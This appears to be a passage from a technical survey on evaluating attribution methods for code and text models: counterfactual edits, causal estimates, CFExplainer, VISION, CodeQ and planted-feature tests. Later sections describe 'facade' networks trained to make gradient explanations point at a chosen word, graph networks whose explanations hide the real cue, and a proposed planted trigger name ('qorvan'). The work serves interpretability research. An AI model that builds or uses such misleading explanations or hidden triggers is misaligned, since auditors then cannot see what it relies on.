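*Follow-up Attention* (2022) used eye tracking instead of labeled lines. It recorded where 25 developers looked, over 92 sessions, as they answered questions about code in Python, C++ and C#. It found that neural models' attention fell on similar parts of the code. The best match came from follow-up attention, a new way of processing the models' attention.

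This tests only plausibility. The models focused on similar parts of the code to the developers but answered less accurately, so similar focus did not imply equal understanding.

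## Counterfactual edits and attribution for models that write code

A deletion test removes parts of a program, so the model may respond to the broken code rather than to the missing evidence. A counterfactual edit produces another valid program, so broken syntax cannot explain a change in the prediction, and the experimenter can more safely treat that change as an effect of the edit.

### Edits that keep or change behavior

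The meaning of the result depends on whether the edit changes what the program does. This made-up function has an overflow:

```c
void save(char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16];
    // one possible edit adds: if (n > 16) return;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);        // overflows if n is above 16
}
```

Renaming `n` or swapping two independent declarations doesn't change the code's behavior, so the detector should give the same answer. A large change in its prediction means that it depends on something unrelated to the flaw, as CodeBERT did with `av_fft_init`. A small change is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the detector treats these two names alike, and a third name might have had more effect.

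Adding the length check removes the overflow, so the right answer is now "safe". If the detector's prediction barely changes, it has missed the repair. If the probability of "vulnerable" falls, the detector has responded to the edit, but it may only be responding to the function's greater length or the new `if`. The line `if (n > 1600) return;` can serve as a control because it has the same form but leaves the overflow in place. If each line, added separately, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the detector is responding to the presence of a check regardless of its limit.

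Valid code can still be unlike the training data, for example if every variable has a random name. This is more likely when a program searches for the smallest edit that flips a prediction, because the search may settle on an edit no programmer would write. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, which ran such searches on three BERT-like models, therefore requires edits to be realistic and plausible.

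### do-code and its confounders

Editing one program shows only how the edit changes the model's prediction for that program. A researcher could compare a model's performance on many buggy and fixed programs to learn whether bugs affect it in general, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) introduced do-code in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* to correct for such differences. Do-code estimates the average effect of a property, such as containing a bug, on a model's predictions, and does not score individual tokens.

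The researcher first draws a causal graph of the property $T$, the outcome $Y$ and the confounders $Z$, which influence both. The second step derives a formula for the effect from the graph, usually

$$p(Y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t, z)\,p(z).$$

The ordinary average uses $p(z \mid t)$ in place of $p(z)$. Suppose a model's error is 1 on short programs and 2 on long ones, and 80% of buggy programs are long but only 20% of fixed ones are. The average error is then 1.8 for buggy programs and 1.2 for fixed ones, although bugs make no difference at either length. The formula gives both groups the same mix of lengths, so the difference disappears.

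The third step is to estimate the effect from data, and the fourth is to try to refute that estimate. Replacing the property with a random placebo should bring the estimate to zero, while adding a random confounder or dropping part of the data should hardly change it.

Palacio and colleagues used code metrics as confounders, including the numbers of lines, loops, comparisons and return statements. The method assumes that the list includes every important common cause and that the property does not change the metrics. The second assumption fails for many repairs. For example, the length check above adds a line, a comparison and a return, so adjusting for those metrics removes part of the repair's effect. When each buggy program has a fixed version, measuring the difference within each pair avoids this problem.

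The outcome in the table is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts the actual code. The three models learned from Java methods:

| | Recurrent | Gated recurrent | GPT-2, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy or fixed: distance between distributions | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Buggy or fixed: estimated effect | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| Comments removed: distance | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
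| Comments removed: estimated effect | 0.0023 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 |
| Near-copies: correlation with edit distance | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Near-copies: effect, adjusted for metrics | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Near-copies: effect, second estimator | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that bugs have no causal influence on these models and that confounding produced the large distances. They point to program length, which had a correlation with cross-entropy of 0.87 in the recurrent model and 0.88 in GPT-2. But the buggy and fixed programs had almost the same lengths, with distributions only 0.06 apart, so length cannot account for a distance of 0.67. The large distances may instead come from the distance measure, which appears to compare averages over random resamples of the data. With 64,722 methods, such averages vary so little that even a trivial difference would separate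 them. The effect of bugs does look tiny, but the evidence that confounding had hidden this is poor.

For comments, adding a random confounder cut the estimate by about half in two of the three models, and the researchers drew no causal conclusion.

The near-copies are pairs of methods that differ only in names, literals, types, layout and comments. Palacio and colleagues found that such differences affect the models, but their two estimators give results that differ by a factor of several hundred. The second estimator treats program length as an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the property under study. Length probably fails that condition, because it correlated strongly with cross-entropy elsewhere. The first estimator's results are also fragile, because a simulated hidden confounder halved them. Names and layout plausibly affect the models, but the size of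 the effect is unknown.

### CFExplainer and the smallest graph change

CFExplainer works on one prediction at a time. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, designed it to find the fewest edges whose removal turns "vulnerable" into "not vulnerable". Like GNNExplainer, it adjusts a mask value for each edge, but it looks for necessary edges instead of sufficient ones. It minimizes

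$$\alpha\,P(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{A}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{BCE}(\tilde{A}, A), \qquad \tilde{A} = A \odot \sigma(M),$$

where $A$ records the edges, $M$ holds the mask values and $\hat y$ is the original prediction. The first term falls as the detector abandons that prediction. The second, a binary cross-entropy, grows as the masked graph departs from the original. After 800 rounds of adjustment, CFExplainer removes the eight edges with the lowest mask values. Eight is a default rather than a minimum, so a second search tries all 255 combinations of those edges for smaller sets that also flip the label.

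Chu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a flaw in the video library FFmpeg. A web server can send a negative chunk size, which the program then uses to calculate how much to write. Removing the data-flow edge from the chunk size to that calculation flips the label, which points a developer to the value that needs checking.

They tested four graph networks on BigVul. The table shows how often an explanation included at least one statement that the patch had changed or deleted:

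| | GCN | GGNN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFExplainer | 61.2% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GNNExplainer | 59.1% | 61.3% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| GNN-LRP | 56.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 48.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 50.0% | 55.4% | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| GradCAM | 44.9% | 56.1% | 44.2% | 41.9% |

CFExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer was small except on GIN, and the patch had changed only 13% to 14% of the statements in its explanations. Its lead was clearer in a test of necessity, which counted how often removing the explanation flipped the predicted label. This is unsurprising, because CFExplainer optimizes for flipping the label. A comparison with removing random edges would have shown how easily the labels flip in these detectors, whose F1 scores were only 51% to 56%.

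Despite its name, CFExplainer works by deletion. When it removes the edge from the chunk size, the graph still contains the statement that uses the chunk size, and no C program would produce such a graph. The objection about out-of-distribution inputs therefore also applies to CFExplainer. A developer could follow up by adding a check to the source, rebuilding the graph and running the detector again.

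### VISION and training on pairs

Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, edited source code and used the results as training data. They took functions from PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset, that involve a single type of weakness, improper input validation. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rewrote each function with as few changes as possible to reverse its label. In one safe function, it added a parameter called `user_input` and passed it on unchecked:

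```c
return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, NULL, 0);                          // original
return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, &user_input, sizeof(user_input));  // rewritten
```

Egea and colleagues trained detectors based on Devign on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions, and tested them all on the same set of pairs. They computed attribution scores with Illuminati, an explainer for graph networks in security. The last two columns show how much the scores varied among vulnerable functions and how far the average scores for vulnerable and safe functions were apart:

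| Originals in training | Accuracy | Both of a pair correct | Score variance | Distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0103 | 0.0006 |
| 70% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 60% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0103 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.0103 | 0.0016 |
| 0% | 79.9% | 41.5% | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |

The gain in accuracy is very large, but a detector could score well on this dataset by recognizing which functions were rewritten. Only 429 of the 13,778 original functions were vulnerable, so nearly every pair consists of a safe function written by a person and a vulnerable one rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. If the test pairs have the same mix, a detector that recognized only the rewriting, perhaps from names like `user_input`, would label about 97% of functions correctly and mislabel both functions in the other 3% of pairs. The detector trained on equal parts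 mislabeled both functions in 3.8% of pairs.

Other evidence suggests that the detectors did not learn this shortcut. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of training examples to balance the labels, which should discourage the shortcut. However, they had only about 340 different vulnerable originals to repeat. The detector trained on 60% originals also made no double errors. Testing the detectors on flaws and repairs written entirely by people would help settle the question.

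Egea and colleagues present the larger distance between classes at 50% as a sign of better explanations. Yet the most accurate detector had one of the smallest distances, smaller than the detector trained only on originals, and the variance hardly changed in any mixture. These measures evidently do not track how well a detector separates vulnerable from safe code. Like contrastivity, they do not test faithfulness.

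The researchers also removed nodes from one function and recorded how the scores of the remaining nodes changed. For the detector trained on originals, the changes centered on `EPERM`, a standard error code, while for the balanced detector they involved the array lookup that contains the flaw. This result is encouraging but comes from a single function. A more direct test would use the pairs to check whether the scores of the edited tokens predict how much the output changes between the two versions.

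### Choosing which output to explain

A detector produces one probability per function, while a model that writes code produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step. A heat map for the latter is meaningful only after someone chooses which output it should explain.

The simplest choice is the logit of one generated token. But much of the prompt may raise the logits of several plausible tokens together, and a developer usually wants to know why the model chose one over another. A contrastive score answers that question. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a version from Yin and Neubig (2022), which takes the gradient of a difference:

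$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model chose, $y_f$ is the alternative and $q$ is the model's output for each. Suppose a model has written `for (i = 0; i` and continues with `<` rather than `<=`. With gradient times input, made-up scores might look like this:

| Earlier token | Score for `<` | Score for `<=` | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
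| `for` | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| `i` | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| `0` | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An ordinary heat map for `<` would highlight `for`, because a `for` loop needs some kind of comparison. Contrasting `<` with `<=` highlights `0`, because loops that start at zero usually stop before the limit.

To explain a whole function, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

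The gradient of this sum treats the code already written as fixed. If a prompt asks for a limit of 16 and the model starts with `#define MAX 16`, its later uses of `MAX` may depend mainly on that line. The prompt could then get low scores for those later tokens, even though the model wrote the line only because of the prompt. Methods that change the prompt and compare complete outputs, such as FeatureSHAP, include these indirect effects.

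### Grading scores with rewritten inputs

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editing test on Gemma-2b also avoids gaps in the input. They trained a second language model to fill masked positions with text that fits a requested label. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest contrastive scores, fills them in with this editor and checks whether Gemma's answer changes. If it doesn't, the test masks another 10%, up to 50% in total.

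They compared the editors with simpler replacements by counting altered reviews that Gemma found less probable than 99% of the originals. The table gives the results for tokens selected by gradient norm:

| Replacement | Gemma fine-tuned for the task | General instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor, GPT-J-6B | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
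| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Mask tokens were among the least harmful replacements for BERT but among the worst for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The ranking of attribution methods for Gemma also depended heavily on the replacement used, while different editors gave largely similar rankings. Fluent rewriting is therefore especially useful for general-purpose models.

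The attribution methods did less well on the general model. On short film reviews with the smallest editor, selecting tokens by gradient norm required changes to 41.4% of tokens, against 44.8% for random selection. This advantage was much smaller than on the fine-tuned model. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the general model.

The poor results for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP may be partly due to how the experiment computed the contrast. For these two methods, it rescaled each answer's vector of scores to the same length before subtracting one from the other. If two tokens score 3 and 0 for the chosen answer and 0 and 0.1 for the alternative, the rescaled contrast is 1 and −1, so the second token looks as important as the first even though it hardly mattered to either answer.

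The test also measures how useful a position is to the editor, which can differ from what Gemma relied on. An editor might flip a review's predicted sentiment by replacing a neutral word with "terrible". In code, it could replace almost any statement with an unsafe call. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only text classification, and a version for code would need to check that the rewritten program compiles.

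### CodeQ's rationales

CodeQ, first described in 2025, looks for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to produce its next token. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, call this set a rationale. The search starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the predicted one:

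$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \arg\max_{j} P(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}).$$

The greedy search stops when the model makes its original prediction. The resulting rationale is sufficient, but the search does not test whether it is necessary and can miss a smaller sufficient set. Like Hase and colleagues, Khati and colleagues first train the models on inputs with tokens dropped at random, so the rationales describe the retrained models rather than the originals.

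CodeQ then sorts the tokens into categories such as loops, identifiers and punctuation, and combines the results over thousands of predictions. In one test on Python completion, structural tokens appeared in rationales about 69,100 times on average and loop tokens 261 times. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model prefers shallow syntax to program logic, but structural tokens are far more common in code, so each count needs to be divided by how often its category occurs in the prompts. The median probability associated with a rationale token was higher for loops, at 0.092, than for structural tokens, at 0.064.

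They defend the categories by showing that grouping the tokens roughly halved the entropy of the rationales. But merging outcomes can never increase entropy, so even a random grouping would probably have reduced it. Comparing the programming categories with random ones of the same sizes would show whether they capture anything beyond the effect of merging.

In the user study, 37 participants marked the tokens they considered responsible for a model's output. The Jaccard overlap between their choices and the rationales, which measures only plausibility, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation.

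### The limits of scale

These results come from small models. CodeQ's completion model has 110 million parameters, and its test-generation model has 400 million. Gemma-2b has about two billion, but it was classifying English text. Khati and colleagues chose their models partly because the method requires changing a model's weights and then running it many times.

Long prompts require many more runs. Choosing seven tokens from a 500-token context takes about 3,500 runs for each output token, slightly more than the 3,048 that Khati and colleagues quote for KernelSHAP. With a 50,000-token context, it would take about 350,000.

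Editing the prompt requires access only to the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Le and colleagues did this when they obscured names in the code they gave to GPT-4o. Because such models can answer the same prompt differently each time, the experimenter has to sample several outputs before and after the edit to separate its effect from chance. Gradient and LRP scores require the weights, so they can be compared with the effects of prompt edits only in models whose weights are available.

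## Testing three architectures with a planted feature

Editing an input shows what changes a model's output, but it rarely reveals everything the model uses, so there is usually no complete list to check attribution scores against. An experimenter who trains the model can create a known feature to check against by adding one that predicts the label to the training data. The experimenter then confirms that the model depends on this feature and checks whether it receives high attribution scores.

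### Plants in images and text

Yona and Greenfeld's paired images follow this plan. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, which required each network to use the object it was trained to name. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. A method that ignored the network would have given the same map for both networks.

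Bastings and colleagues applied the same idea to English texts, using artificial tokens to determine the labels. They added texts with these tokens to the training data, making it 20% larger. When every test text contained planted tokens, the models trained on this data were right at least 99.7% of the time, which shows that they had learned to use the tokens. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which shows that nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

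They also tried plants with two tokens. In one version a token counted only if a second token was present, and in the other the order of the two tokens determined the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that two methods ranked at the top in long film reviews:

| Model and method | One token | Token that needs a second | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 100% | 35% | 81% |
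| LSTM, gradient norm | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| BERT, gradient times input | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| BERT, gradient norm | 99% | 87% | 96% |

Both methods were perfect on the LSTM with the simplest plant and much worse with the others. A method that usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other would score near 50%. The average number of top tokens needed to cover both can then separate methods with similar scores. For one LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments, the norm of the gradient found 56% of the tokens and the mean found 60%, but covering both tokens took, on average, the top 13 with the norm and the top 21 with the mean.

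### When a graph network uses another cue

In graph experiments, the planted feature is usually a motif, a small pattern of connected nodes attached to a random graph. Attaching it can accidentally introduce a second cue. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found that the average number of connections per node was enough to solve three of the four such datasets they examined. In one, graphs with a planted three-by-three grid averaged at least 2.20 connections per node, and graphs without it averaged at most 1.93.

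They trained three networks that all classified these graphs perfectly. GIN and GC are ordinary graph networks, while GESN passes messages with random weights that training never changes. The table compares the scores from class activation mapping (CAM) with two possible answer keys. A value of 1 means that every relevant node outranked every other node, and random scores would get 0.5:

| Nodes counted as relevant | GESN | GIN | GC |
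|---|---|---|---|
| The planted grid | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Nodes with more than three connections | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN relied on the number of connections and the other two relied on the grid. If so, grading CAM against the grid would penalize it for correctly showing what GESN used.

However, they inferred what the networks used from the attribution scores, which such an experiment is supposed to test. On GIN, Integrated Gradients matched the well-connected nodes perfectly and the grid less well (0.86), although GIN had supposedly learned the grid. They explain this by how gradients behave when the nodes carry no meaningful features. GESN's random weights may likewise favor well-connected nodes whatever its output layer has learned. A more direct test would add connections to a graph without a grid until its average passed 2.2. A network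 that relies on the average should then change its answer.

High accuracy does not prove that a model has learned exactly the planted feature. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network that recognized a planted motif of four fully connected nodes with 99.64% accuracy. The network had learned a looser rule that seven other patterns also satisfied, so it was likely to misclassify graphs containing them. Experimenters should therefore test near-copies of the planted feature as well as the feature itself.

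*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) allows for several correct answers by computing the Jaccard index between an explanation and every known answer, then keeping the highest value. This is fair to a method that finds one of two interchangeable motifs. It would not have helped with the grids, because nobody had listed the number of connections as an answer.

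### Adding something the model ignores

The reverse test inserts material that should score near zero. Vitale and colleagues used it on FeatureSHAP, which splits a prompt into parts, such as single requirements or statements of code, then removes different combinations of parts and gives each part a share of the resulting change in the output. They inserted nonsense into prompts, including a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical. In a harder version, they inserted part of another prompt from the same benchmark.

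The table gives the average share of the total score that went to the insertion in the harder version, for prompts that asked for code:

| Source of the scores | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| TokenSHAP, which removes single tokens | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| Another language model's guess | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.146 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP did far better than random scores and TokenSHAP, but only about as well as guesses from GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output without running the model under test. An out-of-place requirement is easy to spot by reading, so a low score for it is weak evidence that a method has measured anything about the model. Vitale and colleagues call low scores for irrelevant parts necessary but not sufficient.

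The filter also favors FeatureSHAP. It keeps a prompt only if the output is the same with and without the insertion, and FeatureSHAP computes its scores from comparisons of this kind. For GPT-4.1-nano, the filter kept only 54 of the benchmark's 1,140 prompts.

To apply this test to gradient scores, the experimenter would also need to confirm that the insertion leaves the output probabilities unchanged. An insertion can change the probability of every output token without changing which token is most likely. The output text then stays the same, but a gradient score above zero may be correct.

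### Models built to mislead gradients

An experimenter can also plant a false explanation. Suppose there are only two tokens, with the numbers 0 and 1 as their embeddings. Adding $5\sin(2\pi x)$ to a model's output, where $x$ is the embedding, doesn't change the output for either token, because the sine is 0 at both values. But the slope of the added term at $x = 1$ is $10\pi$, or about 31, so that token gets a very large gradient score.

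Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did something similar with whole networks. They trained a small "facade" network $g$ to give nearly equal probabilities to all labels while having large gradients at a chosen word. They then merged it with an ordinary classifier $f$:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x).$$

The merged BERT classifier for film reviews made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The table shows how often each method gave its highest score to the first word of a review, which was the facade's target:

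| Method | BERT, original | BERT, merged | LSTM, original | LSTM, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.1% | 81.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 2.1% | 81.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 6.1% | 3.8% |

Integrated Gradients resisted the manipulation because it adds up slopes along a path. In the sine example, the slopes between 0 and 1 cancel, so the added term contributes nothing to the score. This protection is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original BERT to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews.

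The merged model's gradients are correct derivatives, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone replaced the first word. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme mismatch, but an outside supplier could build one deliberately. A method that passed a planted-feature test on an unmanipulated model would therefore not be safe to use on the supplier's. Replacing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes would expose the manipulation.

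Deletion tests may miss a planted false explanation. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied graph networks whose first stage selects a few nodes as an explanation and whose second stage predicts from those nodes. In one task, the label depended on whether a graph had more red or blue nodes, and every graph also contained one green and one violet node. The researchers trained the first stage to count the red and blue nodes but pass on only the green node for one answer and only the violet node for the other. One such network classified every graph correctly, though its explanations contained no red or blue nodes.

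They used the same method on graphs of molecules. A version of fidelity-plus, which removes the explanation and measures the change, rejected only 4% to 5% of the false explanations. A new measure by Azzolin and colleagues rejected 94% to 97% of them, but only about half of those on the colored graphs. Building a known answer into the training data is therefore a useful way to check deletion tests as well as attribution methods.

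### A procedure for source code

None of these experiments compared an LSTM, a transformer and a graph network on the same code. The following procedure would do so for vulnerability detection, using a variable name as the plant:

1. Take a balanced collection of C functions labeled vulnerable or safe. Remove duplicates, and keep functions that have at least two local variables and fit into all three models. Use the same training and test functions for every model.
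2. Invent a name that does not occur in the data, such as `qorvan`. In half of the vulnerable training functions, rename one randomly chosen local variable to `qorvan`. Separately, rename another variable to `teluma` in half of the functions of each class. This second name is a decoy that says nothing about the label.
3. Train each architecture five times from different random weights. Train a comparison model of each kind without the plant's link to the label, by spreading the same number of `qorvan` variables equally over both classes.
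4. Confirm reliance by toggling the name. Take safe test functions that the model labels correctly, rename a variable to `qorvan` and record how often the answer changes to "vulnerable". Continue until 1,000 answers have changed. Repeat the renaming with `teluma` and with near-copies such as `qorvin`.
5. Compute attribution scores for the "vulnerable" logit on those 1,000 renamed functions, and convert them to scores for source tokens.
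6. Count how often `qorvan` ranks first. On the same functions, do the same for a random ranking, for an untrained copy of the network and for the comparison model.

Planting the name in only half of the vulnerable functions forces the model to learn ordinary evidence for the other half. A correct prediction on a vulnerable function containing `qorvan` may still be due to the flaw itself, so the test toggles the name in safe functions. If the prediction for a safe function flips after a renaming, only the name can be responsible.

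Renaming also leaves the code's behavior and the shape of its graph unchanged, so the graph network cannot use the number of connections instead of the name. The experimenter has to turn off any preprocessing that replaces names with placeholders. The comparison model's training data needs to include `qorvan` because a name might get high scores just for being unfamiliar.

To convert the transformer's scores to source tokens, the experimenter adds up the signed scores of a name's pieces, as before. In the graph network, the experimenter assigns edge scores to the adjacent nodes, then each node's score to its token. Nodes for whole loops or blocks have no single token, so the experimenter leaves them out of the ranking but should report their share of the total score. Otherwise, a method that gave most of its relevance to the root of the syntax tree would look better than it is.

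A variable usually appears several times in a function. The simplest rule is to count a success if any occurrence ranks first, and to apply the same rule to the random ranking. If three of a function's 100 tokens are `qorvan`, a random ranking succeeds 3% of the time. Occlusion should replace all the occurrences together, because replacing one at a time can miss evidence that the others duplicate.

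Before the test, the experimenter should use separate functions to fix the other settings, such as the baseline input, the rule for gates and the way of combining embedding dimensions. This keeps methods with more settings from gaining an advantage.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. They show what one attribution method might produce with one trained network of each kind:

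| | LSTM | Transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by renaming to `qorvan` | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Answers changed by renaming to `teluma` | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| `qorvan` ranks first | 90% | 35% | 88% |
| Random ranking | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Untrained copy | 4% | 3% | 81% |
| Comparison model | 6% | 5% | 84% |

For a success rate of 90% on 1,000 functions, the 95% margin of error is

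$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The LSTM's true rate is therefore probably between 88% and 92%. The margin for the difference between the LSTM and the graph network is nearly 3 points if the two sets of functions are independent, so 90% and 88% are not distinguishable.

That margin accounts only for which functions were tested. Suppose the five trained LSTMs had success rates of 97%, 93%, 90%, 88% and 82%. The average is still 90%, but the margin for the average across networks trained this way is about 7 points. Reducing that margin would require training more networks, since testing more functions would hardly change it.

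The LSTM's column shows the hoped-for result. The network depends on `qorvan`, the method finds it, and the three references show that neither chance nor the architecture explains this success.

On the transformer, the method misses `qorvan`, even though this name changes nearly every answer. The experimenter should check whether `qorvan` has a large score with the wrong sign, and whether the method finds it with another baseline or another way of combining dimensions. If any of these checks reveals the name, a setting caused the miss. If none does, a developer should not rely on this method to find even a simple shortcut in a transformer of this kind.

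The graph network's 88% is weak evidence that the method detects what the network learned, because the method highlights `qorvan` almost as often, 81% of the time, in an untrained copy. This may be because the renamed variables have many connections or because the name's vector is unusually long. Repeating the test with rarely used variables would help identify the cause.

If renaming to `qorvan` changed only 40% of the answers, the network would have learned the planted feature poorly, and a low success rate would be weak evidence against the method. Planting the name in more functions might fix this. If `qorvan` ranked first in the comparison model but not in the untrained copy, training might have made the network sensitive to rare names in general. Toggling the name in the comparison model's inputs would show whether that sensitivity was real.

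The decoy, `teluma`, provides a check like the one on FeatureSHAP. If it often ranked near the top even though renaming a variable to `teluma` changed neither the answers nor the logit, the scores would be responding to unusual names rather than to what the network uses. If a method found `qorvan` nearly every time in all three architectures, the test would be too easy to show which architecture the method explains best.

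### From a planted name to natural evidence

A planted name is unusually easy to find because a single token has a large effect by itself. Most real flaws have no such token. In the earlier `save` function, the overflow depends on the size of `buf`, the length passed to `memcpy` and the lack of a check between them, which no token represents. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises the same difficulty for planted motifs, since a network may predict one class because it detects no evidence for the other.

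Published results show that an attribution method's success on one planted feature does not reliably carry over to another. Gradient times input fell from 100% to 35% on an LSTM when the label depended on two tokens instead of one. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the unfaithfulness of explanations, using a measure based on keeping only the top-scored parts, was about 60% lower when the planted pattern was a triangle than when it was a larger "house". Failure does not reliably carry over either. For BERT on short film reviews, gradient times input found 29% of single planted tokens but 58% of the tokens when one needed another to count.

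Harder planted features can narrow the gap. For example, `qorvan` could predict "vulnerable" only in functions that also call `memset`, or only when the variable's value reaches a particular call. The second version would be especially useful for comparing architectures, because a code graph can represent the link from variable to call as a few data-flow edges, while an LSTM has to carry the information across all the tokens in between. The toggling test would then have to change the name and the link separately, to confirm that the network's prediction depends on both.

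Even a varied set of planted features covers only the kinds of evidence that the experimenter thought of. The networks with planted features also differ from the detector that a developer wants to explain, which may have learned to combine dozens of weak cues. The developer can still test attribution scores for that detector by editing the highlighted code in ways that keep it valid and checking whether the prediction changes as the scores imply.
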